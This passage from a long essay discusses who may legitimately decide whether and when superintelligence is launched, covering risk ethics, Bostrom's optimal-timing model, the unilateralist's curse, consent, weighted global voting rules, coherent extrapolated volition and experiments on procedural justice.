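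In the running example, the launch has a 4% chance of catastrophe. If success would give everyone a much longer and better life, then before the launch each person faces a 4% chance of death and a 96% chance of an enormous gain. The same people bear the risk and receive the benefit, so nobody can complain of being sacrificed for somebody else, and many people could reasonably accept the gamble. The assessment changes if we judge the launch by its outcome. If it fails, eight billion people have the gravest possible complaint, and nobody survives with a gain to weigh against it. If that complaint counts in full however unlikely the failure was, the launch is wrong at a 4% risk and would still be wrong at a risk of one in a billion.

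A contractualist who finds this absurd can discount the complaint by the probability that anyone will have it. But suppose the choice is between the gamble, which has a 4% chance of killing everyone, and a launch that is certain to kill a random 4% of people, about 320 million. Each person's risk is the same in both. Someone is certain to have the complaint in the second launch, while there is only a 4% chance that anyone will have it in the first, so the gamble is much less wrong under the discounted test. Most people would say the reverse, partly because extinction also ends every later generation. Contractualism has trouble counting those generations, since people who never exist have no complaints.

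### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disputes these arguments' assumption that not building superintelligence is the safe choice. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a superintelligence might cure. He therefore argues that the gamble is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The people who die during a delay haven't agreed to it either.

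Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, remaining life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to about 33%.

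A launch can be delayed while safety improves, so the more useful question is how long to wait. If each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, then under Bostrom's simplest formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, the deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the added safety. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months.

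The answer is sensitive to the death rate, and the formula's rate is too high for short delays. It assumes that one person in forty dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is less than one person in a hundred a year. Using the real rate in the same formula lowers the launch point to about 6% and lengthens the wait from eight months to about a decade. Bostrom also adds discounting, aversion to risk and safety tests, and still usually finds that modest delays are best. He thinks the most valuable pause comes just after the technology exists and before its full deployment, when researchers can study the real system, so he favors reaching that point quickly and then deploying slowly.

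He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving projects underground or creating a system of control that becomes totalitarian, and he says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, was less careful in *Import AI 445*, where he headed his summary with the conclusion that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it".

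Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from launching advanced AI early, so Scanlon's test may not favour caution. If waiting ten years would lower the chance that the launch kills everyone from 10% to 2%, a woman who will otherwise die within the decade has a 90% chance of being saved by an immediate launch and none if it is delayed. A healthy man of twenty has a 90% chance of surviving an immediate launch, and about a 97% chance of surviving both the decade and a later launch. Her complaint against delay is far stronger than his complaint against haste, and if complaints are compared one at a time, it makes no difference that billions of people are in his position.

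The usual answer is that failing to rescue someone is different from endangering someone. The woman wants a rescue that exposes the man to a danger he would otherwise avoid. A dying patient can't demand that a drug company test her only hope of a cure on strangers without asking them. The woman's claim also depends on superintelligence curing her illness in time, which nobody can promise. But this answer is weaker than it looks, because a government that forbids the launch would be stopping a rescue that others were attempting, which is worse than not attempting one.

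A simpler reply uses Bostrom's own comparison to surgery. His figures are relevant to what the patient should choose, but surgeons may not operate on a competent patient who refuses.

Other replies dispute the values in the model. One of Bostrom's footnotes allows the probability of doom to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. Readers soon noticed that the same inequality would then justify a launch certain to kill 97% of people, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Such a launch would raise everyone's life expectancy as judged beforehand, yet very few people would call it permissible. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that people want things other than years of life, such as happy children, a world they understand, and a world that doesn't end. The reply granted this and added that people also want to save their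 parents. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although he is 58 and the argument for haste is supposed to protect his own life expectancy too.

The people making the decision may also accept worse odds than the public should. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks, because they give no weight to the loss of later generations.

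### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions wouldn't solve the problem, because several developers can each take the step alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who all want what is best for everyone and each estimate, with some error, whether a project is worth doing. If any one of them can go ahead, the most optimistic one decides. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He thought a few could do little harm.

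If *N* actors each have an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step to be safe, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten developers and a 5% chance of error for each, the world faces a risk of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, which is eight times the risk from any one developer.

The formula assumes that the actors err independently, but AI developers probably don't, because they read the same papers, use similar methods and hire one another's staff. If their judgments were identical, the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step would fall back to 5%. If they shared a single judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 22.5%. But correlation also makes majority voting a weaker remedy. A majority of ten independent developers would almost never approve the harmful step, but if they shared a judgment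 half the time, they would approve it about one time in forty.

The 5% may also be too low. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have become able to carry it out. The companies that can now build the most advanced systems were disproportionately founded by people who thought it could be done safely.

Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is for each actor to become less ready to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. Actors can share their evidence before anyone decides. Each can also correct its own estimate by asking what would follow if that estimate were the most optimistic. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the project's value to be above zero, but when there are four actors, each should do so only if its estimate exceeds the typical size of an error. Or actors can keep their opinions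 but defer in what they do to existing law, a majority vote, or their best guess of how a vote would go. American microbiologists came close to this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following year agreed on guidelines. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), adds that there may be a duty to build institutions that make such situations rarer.

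Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. They say it might seem morally better to let everyone affected vote if two of the three actors who could take a step favour it but nearly all of the millions it would affect are opposed. This is the closest their argument comes to requiring public consent.

The same arithmetic applies when everyone must agree, because any one member can then block a good project. If a halt to dangerous AI needed the approval of ten governments, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the halt would fail about 40% of the time. With more than 190 states it would almost certainly fail. The curse also applies to the company in the running case. Several developers might each consider shutting down the others, and the one that did so would probably be the one most convinced of its own judgment.

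Others think the principle would have done harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that much of what people now call progress began with dissidents acting against the opinion of their time. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some recklessness did them good. A further answer, in the case of extinction, is that the historical record contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

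### Use, elections and silence

The companies might reply that the public has accepted the risk by using their products, but customers can't accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of everyone else. The columnist in Daily Maverick notes that markets usually decide which products are worth their price, and governments step in against poisons or unsafe workplaces, but thinks this arrangement fails for AI because AI's influence on people's beliefs is so hard to trace.

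Using a chatbot isn't good evidence that even the user accepts the risk. Cancelling one subscription doesn't make the world measurably safer, so a person who thinks the AI race is madness has little reason to give up a useful tool. Some people use the systems because their employers require it.

Elections have a better claim to make such a risk legitimate. Citizens who never agreed to a nuclear power station may still owe its licence some respect, because a government they could vote out approved it under a law they could change. If a party campaigned on allowing the development of superintelligence, stated the danger honestly and won, the country's voters would have accepted the risk to some extent. But the risk extends far beyond the country, and the United States, home to most of the leading companies, has about 4% of the world's population. People who lose an election also normally put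 up with the result because they might win the next one, which they could not do after a catastrophe of this kind.

Silence can count as consent under the right conditions. John Simmons, who doubts that most citizens have consented to their states, accepts that when a chairman proposes to move a meeting and nobody speaks up, everyone has agreed. People must know that their silence will count, and they must have a definite time in which to object, an easy way to do it, and no terrible penalty for doing it. Nobody has told the public that its silence about superintelligence will count as agreement or set a date for objections. Not everyone has been silent, either. Rost counts more than 133,000 signatures on the 2025 statement.

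These doubts apply equally to delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that might postpone superintelligence for decades, and acknowledges that this would forgo benefits. A person with a fatal illness has not agreed to the delay just because she fails to protest, and she has as much right as anyone else to a say in it.

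## Arguments on who is entitled to choose the outcome

If the dying woman and the healthy young man both deserve a say in when superintelligence arrives, so do many other people, and someone has to decide who they are and how much each person's say should count. A vote can't settle that, because someone must decide who the voters are before a vote can be held. Philosophers call this the boundary problem.

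### Affected or subject

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Robert Dahl proposed the well-known all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a right to take part in a government if its decisions affect them. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle includes far more people than it seems to. Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. The only way to avoid this circularity is to include everyone whom any option might affect, which for most decisions means nearly the whole world. Including that many people would be strange for a decision about a town's bus routes, but not for one about superintelligence, which could kill or enrich anyone.

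The all-subjected principle gives a say only to those who must obey the decision. Dahl leaned towards it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), arguing that nearly all adults bound by the laws should have a vote. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it coerces. He concluded that foreigners should have a say in how the state controls its border, since border guards coerce them too.

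Both principles give everyone a say in the running case, where the company imposes its ban on the whole world. They give different answers if the United States licenses a company to build a superintelligence. The licence binds nobody in Kenya, so the all-subjected principle gives Kenyans no say even though the launch might kill them, which counts heavily against the principle. The all-affected principle does give them a say, but it also gives them a say in American interest rates. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) would avoid this by dividing power in proportion to each person's stake. The risk of extinction would then give people large but unequal shares, and no neutral method exists for comparing the dying woman's stake with the young man's.

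David Miller is sceptical of such a wide electorate. In *Democracy's Domain* (2009) he argues that democracy needs voters who trust one another enough to exchange reasons and accept defeat, and that the world's population has little of that trust. In a later reply to Abizadeh he distinguishes coercion, which forces a person to do a particular thing, from prevention, which closes one option and leaves the rest open. The company's ban is only prevention in this sense, so it needs a good justification, but the laboratories it stops need not have had a vote. This defence is much weaker once the company's owners begin deciding who may use advanced AI and for what, because they then control most of the options.

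Having a say can also mean having little influence. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "Right to AI" for every community that AI systems affect, meaning power to help set the systems' objectives and acceptable risks. Using Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which runs from manipulation through consultation to citizen control, they place most present AI practice no higher than consultation. Their proposals, such as local AI councils and public audits, suit a system that screens welfare claims in one city but are harder to apply to a single launch that affects everybody.

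### Children, future people and AI systems

About 2.4 billion people are under 18. They would live longest under any settlement, but almost none of them can vote. Dahl thought adults could exclude children because children can't yet judge their own interests, but a ten-year-old will be able to do so long before the settlement ends. Some reformers would give parents extra votes to cast for their children. This would count the children, but a parent's wish for a cure for her own illness may conflict with her wish for her son to grow up safely.

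Future generations can't vote or dismiss whoever speaks for them, and the decision partly determines which people will exist. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review and advise public bodies but can't overrule them. Giving such an official a vote in proportion to the number of future people would be a mistake, because there may be trillions of them. The official would outvote everyone alive, and whoever appointed the official would in effect decide alone.

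If some AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, the all-affected principle gives them a say as well. But a developer can copy a system a billion times and choose what it wants, so giving each copy a vote would in effect give the developer a billion votes. Delaying their inclusion is the cautious course, because humans can admit AI systems to the electorate later but could probably never vote a billion copies back out. However, people who already have the vote have usually found reasons that seemed good to them for making others wait, including women and slaves, who were excluded for a very long time.

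### One government, or a few

The simplest option is to let one elected government choose, most likely that of the United States. Congress could license, forbid or take over the most advanced projects under laws that already bind the leading companies, and American voters could punish it for choosing badly. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership and influence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do.) He also doubts that American voters would really control it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, and Vice President Harry Truman didn't learn of it until Roosevelt died. An AI able to automate policing and propaganda could also help a government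 stop answering to its voters.

A coalition of democracies would put some checks on Washington, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by nine countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. The largest questions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and its leadership could switch off the data centres.

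The note concedes that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The founders have about 9% of that population but 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for the largest decisions, so together they could make even those without anyone else. Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because each member fears the others and will insist on safeguards. That is a good reason for a German or a Canadian to prefer the coalition, but a weaker one for an Indian, since the safeguards protect the founders from one another.

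The United States and China could instead decide together. They have about a fifth of the world's people and most of its computing power for AI, so they could enforce a halt better than any other pair, and each could guard against cheating by the other. Everyone else would have to hope that the two governments' interests matched their own. Those interests probably do match on avoiding extinction, but the two governments have strong reason to favour themselves when dividing the benefits.

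Nearly every country belongs to the UN. Its General Assembly gives each of 193 states one vote but mostly makes recommendations. Its Security Council can bind states, but any of the five permanent members can block a decision. Forethought accepts that a UN-led project would be more legitimate than the coalition it proposes and more likely to include China. It objects that such a project would be less feasible, more prone to stalemate and more accommodating to authoritarian governments. Bostrom adds that powerful countries have little incentive to join and that a staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep secrets. These objections concern whether the UN could do the work itself, and it could still approve or reject a settlement that others carried out.

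### The same question under four voting rules

Even if every state takes part, someone must decide how to weight their votes. The shares below use the UN's 193 members, 2025 figures for population and for GDP at market exchange rates, and an estimate of AI computing power from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. That estimate puts about 75% of the computing power in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. The computing column is the least precise, because the estimate dates from early 2025 and covers only some of the world's machines. The row for the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, covers its 134 listed members, including India and China, although China says it only supports the group.

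| | One state, one vote | Population | GDP | AI computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4.2% | 26% | about 75% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 17% | about 15% |
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 4% | under 10% |
| European Union | 14% | 5.5% | 18% | under 10% |
| G77 with China | 69% | 80% | 34% | 15–25% |

The same votes can pass or defeat a proposal depending on how they are weighted. Suppose the G77 and China propose to put the most advanced AI under a common authority and share its profits among all countries, and everyone else votes against. The proposal wins a two-thirds majority if votes are counted by state (69%) or by population (80%). It fails if votes are weighted by GDP, because it gets only about a third of them, or by computing power, because the United States has enough to defeat it alone.

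If the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan backed a counter-proposal to leave advanced AI to national licensing, it would get about half the votes weighted by GDP and about 12% weighted by population. Weighting by population also gives the governments of China and India great power. If both left the common authority, its share of the world's people would fall from 80% to 45%, although it would still have two-thirds of the states.

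Each rule has an argument in its favor. Counting states protects small countries, though two-thirds of the states can represent as little as 8% of humanity. Counting people treats individuals as equals. Weighting by wealth, much as the International Monetary Fund does, rests on the theory that those who pay should decide. The case for weighting by computing power is that a halt won't work without the countries that have the machines, even if most of humanity supports it, though this weighting seems to reward whoever is already ahead.

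One compromise would be to require two majorities, as the EU does when it requires 55% of its states representing 65% of its people. If a proposal needed the support of countries with most of the world's people and most of its computing power, the United States could block anything, and so could the G77 with China. If the AI race continues by default when no proposal passes, the leading countries can refuse every offer, but if development halts by default, they must make offers that others will accept. The choice of default may therefore matter more than how votes are weighted.

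### Governments that nobody elected

All four rules count governments, and many governments don't answer to their people. V-Dem, a research institute that grades political systems, estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's population lives in autocracies. If votes are weighted by population, China's government casts 17% of them, but its vote doesn't show that its 1.4 billion people consent. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argued for a similar reason in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) that the agreement of states isn't enough to make an international body legitimate.

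Counting only democracies doesn't solve the problem. People who have no vote at home would also lose their only representative abroad, however badly it represents them, and about 28% of humanity would decide for the rest. Someone would also have to decide which countries qualify. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, while other indexes call it a flawed democracy, so whether 18% of the world's people count would depend on one contested classification.

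A better reply is that the answer depends on what the government is agreeing to. An autocrat doesn't want to die in a catastrophe any more than his subjects do, so his support for a halt is fair evidence that a halt serves them. But he may gladly accept a settlement that supplies him with AI for surveillance, and his signature on that treaty is evidence only that it benefits him. An undemocratic government's agreement is never the consent of its people. It is a tolerable substitute on some questions, but not on how power should be shared.

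### Asking people directly

A global referendum would let people decide directly instead of through their governments. Nearly six billion adults could vote, about nine times as many as took part in India's 2024 election, the largest ever held. But many of them live in countries whose rulers don't allow free votes and would have to permit this one. Whoever writes the question would also have much of the power, because they could choose to ask "Should superintelligence be banned until it is safe?" instead of "Should cures for ageing wait?"

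A citizens' assembly is easier to organise, and several bodies have already held panels on AI. Organisers choose people by lot, brief them and let them debate. A thousand people drawn at random from the world's population would include about 170 Chinese citizens, 180 Indians and 40 Americans. Some members might risk arrest by speaking freely.

An assembly's claim to speak for everyone rests on what Revel and Pénigaud call the microcosm hypothesis, that a good enough sample stands for the whole population. They note that deliberative polls still offer a fixed list of options, and describe software that lets participants write their own statements and then picks out those that win support from people who otherwise disagree. That software replaces majority rule with a rule its designers chose. Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objects that citizens outside the assembly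 would have to defer blindly to a group they can't hold to account. Her objection is strong if the assembly's decision is binding, but weak if the assembly writes the question for a referendum.

### Shareholders

Bostrom's Open Global Investment proposal would let anyone buy influence over AGI development. One or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Governments would promise not to seize the companies. Shareholders could vote, rivals would have a reason to invest instead of racing, and existing property law would support the arrangement. Bostrom regards the present situation as an imperfect version of the proposal and doesn't claim to be highly confident in it.

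He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but compares this with the realistic alternative, a nationalised American project in which 4.2% of humanity holds all the influence equally. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership and about 0.96 for the nationalised project, so share ownership is less unequal.

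Counting how many people would hold half the influence gives the opposite answer. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and shares are more concentrated than wealth. About 80 million people would therefore hold half the influence in his company, while about 170 million would hold half in the American project. His illustrative share classes, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes a share, could concentrate influence further. The top class is partly for founders. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in that class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

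Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for the poor and let them vote on how to use the shares. That would help if they did so, but buying a share, like buying a chatbot subscription, does not mean agreeing to the settlement.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. For example, a company could adopt it by promising to share profits above a trillion dollars a year equally among everyone. Because the principle specifies who should benefit but not who decides, the company in the running case could follow it faithfully and still rule alone, interpreting the shared ideals for itself.

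### Leaving the choice for later

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) suggests that nobody should choose yet. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then spend a long time working out what is worth doing before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Ord, William MacAskill and others call this the long reflection. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, collects proposed lengths ranging from centuries to perhaps a million years. Everyone could in principle consent to this reflection, because agreeing to wait doesn't require agreeing about anything else.

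But someone would have to enforce a long reflection. Hanson objects that small choices constantly add up to irreversible changes, so preventing them for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that merely prevented nuclear war. A group that broke ranks early could also gain a great deal. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that the proposal is circular, because eliminating the risk of nuclear war might already require a global government or a single power with all the weapons, and whether to create one is the sort of question the reflection was supposed to settle. A commenter in the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the real disagreement is about values, since Hanson doesn't much want the future to suit present human values. If so, holding the reflection already favors one side of that disagreement.

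Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes a less demanding goal. MacAskill uses the word for a state of society that is on course for a very good future without having settled what that future is. This doesn't require locking anything in, but someone still has to judge whether society is on course. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) had already accused MacAskill and his movement of claiming to legislate for humanity without its consent, and remarked that most of his own examples of lasting values had spread by conquest. The accusation is harsh, since their main request is to keep options open, but deciding which options matter is also a kind of power. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that the whole debate pays too little attention to institutions, and that choosing the right ones may matter more than imagining the best final state. If so, the people entitled to choose an outcome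 would mostly be choosing courts, elections and ways to undo mistakes.

### An AI that works out what people would want

The company could also hand the question to its superintelligence. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) imagines Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would apply this reasoning to all of humanity, working out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up longer together. It would act only where the answers agreed.

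Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the majority would not always prevail, because a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Programmers would count for no more than anyone else. Yudkowsky reached that rule by asking what he would advise terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and sincerely did not want to ruin the future. He would tell them to include everybody, so he concluded that he must do the same. He meant the proposal only as a starting point, which could replace itself with whatever system people would prefer, and he called his essay on it obsolete two days after drafting it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, says that nobody should try this with a first AI.

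The consent involved is hypothetical: it is what people would agree to under the most idealized conditions. Yudkowsky recognizes the danger of relying on such consent in ordinary life. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should trust a politician who claims to serve Fred's deeper wishes over his protests. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence is different because it could extrapolate those wishes reliably. But Fred can't check that, so to him the claim made for the machine looks the same as the politician's.

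Arbital makes a better argument: people could agree on the procedure beforehand, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it. If people actually chose the procedure before anyone knew its results, they would have consented to the procedure, though not to the outcome.

They would first have to agree on whom to extrapolate. Arbital's proposal includes every living human, including infants and members of uncontacted tribes. It leaves out the dead, animals and other intelligent species, though the living could still choose to protect them. A reader commented on the page that other rules are just as natural, such as counting everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence. Equal weights would also take power away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.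 This repeats the dispute over voting rules, except that the losers would have to give way before anyone could tell them what they would lose.

The method for combining people's wishes can also go badly wrong. In one version, imaginary delegates bargain on everyone's behalf, and if they fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random as dictator. Thomas Cederborg considered a case where 1% of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that suffering is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Failure to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the other 99% would give up almost everything to avoid it. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in 2023.

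Because such mistakes are possible, someone ought to check the result before the AI acts on it. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", one broad-minded person who would see the outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests instead using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, to approve or reject the result for everyone. Either check might prevent a disaster, but it would also give one person, or the project's contributors, a veto that no one else has.

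## Experiments on whether a fair procedure makes people accept a decision

Whoever chooses the settlement, many people will have to live with one they didn't want, and how long it lasts depends partly on how they respond. Scharpf argued that people accept burdensome rules more willingly when they believe the ruler has the right to make them, but this doesn't explain where that belief comes from. One influential answer is that it comes from a fair procedure, which can persuade even people who dislike the result. If so, the company in the running case gave up a way to gain acceptance when it acted without asking anyone.

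### The procedural justice claim

The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts were legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. People's views of legitimacy depended more on whether officers and judges had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. This idea is known as the theory of procedural justice. For example, a motorist may accept a parking fine if the official hears her explanation, applies the same rule to every car and is polite.

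Psychologists disagree about why fair treatment matters so much. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker thought people want a say because it gives them some control over the result. Allan Lind and Tyler thought a hearing also shows people that the group respects them. Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested these explanations in 1990 with students who had to meet a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only after he had announced it, and some not at all. Students who spoke too late to change anything still found the procedure fairer than students who never spoke did.

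Robert MacCoun, reviewing the research, warned that caring about fair procedure leaves people "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation". A developer could hold hearings on superintelligence, change none of its plans, and still seem more legitimate for having held them.

Interviews like Tyler's can't show what causes what, because winning a case may lead people to remember the judge as fair. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the procedure at random.

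### The same rule, chosen or imposed

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, paid 276 students at Brown University to play a game in groups of four. In each round, two players chose separately whether to cooperate. If both did, each earned 50 points, and if neither did, each earned 40. If only one cooperated, that player earned 10 and the other earned 60. Each player therefore earned more by not cooperating, whatever the other did. By the tenth round, players cooperated only 7% of the time.

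The groups then voted on a fine that cut the cheat's payoff from 60 points to 48, which made cooperating the better reply to a partner who cooperated. In some groups the computer followed the vote. In others it told the players that it had ignored the vote and decided at random whether to impose the fine. The table shows how many players cooperated in the next round in groups that ended up with the fine.

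| | Group voted for the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row overstates the effect of voting, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who like fines. Comparing players who voted the same way removes that bias. Supporters of the fine cooperated 24 percentage points more often when their group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

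In that round, opponents of the fine cooperated no more when their group had chosen it by vote than when a computer had imposed it. Procedural justice theory is about people like them, because the decision went against them. The evidence is weak, because only 17 players had voted against a fine that their group then adopted, so one player's choice changes their cooperation rate by about six percentage points. In some later rounds opponents cooperated more under a fine that their group had chosen, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, but the difference had mostly faded by the end.

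Dal Bó and colleagues rule out the explanation that the vote worked only by revealing how many players liked the fine. The vote may have led players to expect one another to cooperate. Those expectations mattered because, even with the fine, a player gained by cooperating only if he was about 94% sure that his partner would too. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, gives this explanation some support. It confirms the vote's effect in the 2010 data by a different method but finds no effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort.

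A halt to AI development is more like the game than the task, because a laboratory has less reason to stop if it expects others to cheat. If the result carries over, a government that wanted the race stopped, and so was the company's natural ally, might work hard to enforce a ban it had voted for but do much less to enforce the same ban if the company imposed it. The result may not carry over, though, because the students played for about $25 each over half an hour.

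### Getting the result one wanted

Most of the evidence against procedural justice theory comes from Sweden. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports 28 experiments, mostly with high-school students. In nine of them, the researchers gave school classes about $290 on average to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and randomly assigned the procedure for deciding. In one experiment, they made some classes vote a second time, hoping to help the option that had lost. In most of the other experiments, students imagined a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools, made by referendum, the elected council or expert officials. All students had said beforehand which result they wanted, so the researchers knew who had lost.

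Students thought some procedures were fairer than others, and those who thought the procedure was fair were more willing to accept the result, as the theory predicts. But getting the result they wanted affected acceptance far more than any change the researchers made to the procedure. Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that democratic governments can gain little acceptance for their policies by improving how they make decisions.

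Part of the reason is that a better procedure must first make people see the process as fairer, and that perception must then make them more accepting. In a made-up example, if a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.3 points and each of those points adds 0.4 points of acceptance, acceptance rises by only 0.12 points. Losing lowers acceptance directly and also makes the same procedure look less fair.

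Politicians can make people who disagree with a decision a little more willing to accept it. A survey experiment and case study by Esaiasson found that listening to people and explaining the decision increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. Listening and explaining worked only if people believed that the politicians had paid attention, and those who disliked the policy found that hard to believe.

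Higher stakes might change these results, but the evidence conflicts on how. In survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States, Timothy Earle and Michael Siegrist found that procedure made no difference when the issue was important to the people affected. But in an online experiment in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, just before its 2011 election, participants accepted decisions about equally regardless of who made them, except when their core interests were at stake. In those cases, they wanted more direct control.

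Strong moral conviction seems to weaken the effect of a fair procedure. In 2000 American federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from relatives in Miami to return him to his father. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after the raid, and found that people with strong moral views about the case judged the fairness of what happened mainly by whether the boy went where they thought he should. People who believe that superintelligence will kill everyone, or that delaying it will let sick people die, would presumably judge the fairness of a vote on it mainly by the result.

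### International bodies

A global decision on AI would probably involve an international body, and most people know less about such bodies than Swedish students know about their town council. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg described international bodies to people in four countries in different parts of the world. They randomly varied how the bodies made decisions and how well they performed, and both affected people's confidence in the bodies. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found in 2013 that people thought better of global environmental negotiations when civil society groups took part.

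These results suggest a larger role for procedure than the Swedish ones do. The most likely explanation is that the respondents were judging an institution in general and had not just lost a decision they cared about. So a well-designed world body might start with a lot of goodwill but lose it among the people it first ruled against.

The experiment closest to the choice between settlements is about who should write the rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In their conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, but not superintelligence.

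Respondents chose proposals meant to protect people's safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to promote innovation. Whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international, each made a difference of only about three points. Here too, people cared more about what the rules would do for them than about who decided on them.

The averages obscure national differences that are a problem for any world body. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the two countries that could most easily defeat a worldwide settlement. Brazilians also slightly preferred self-regulation by firms to regulation by governments.

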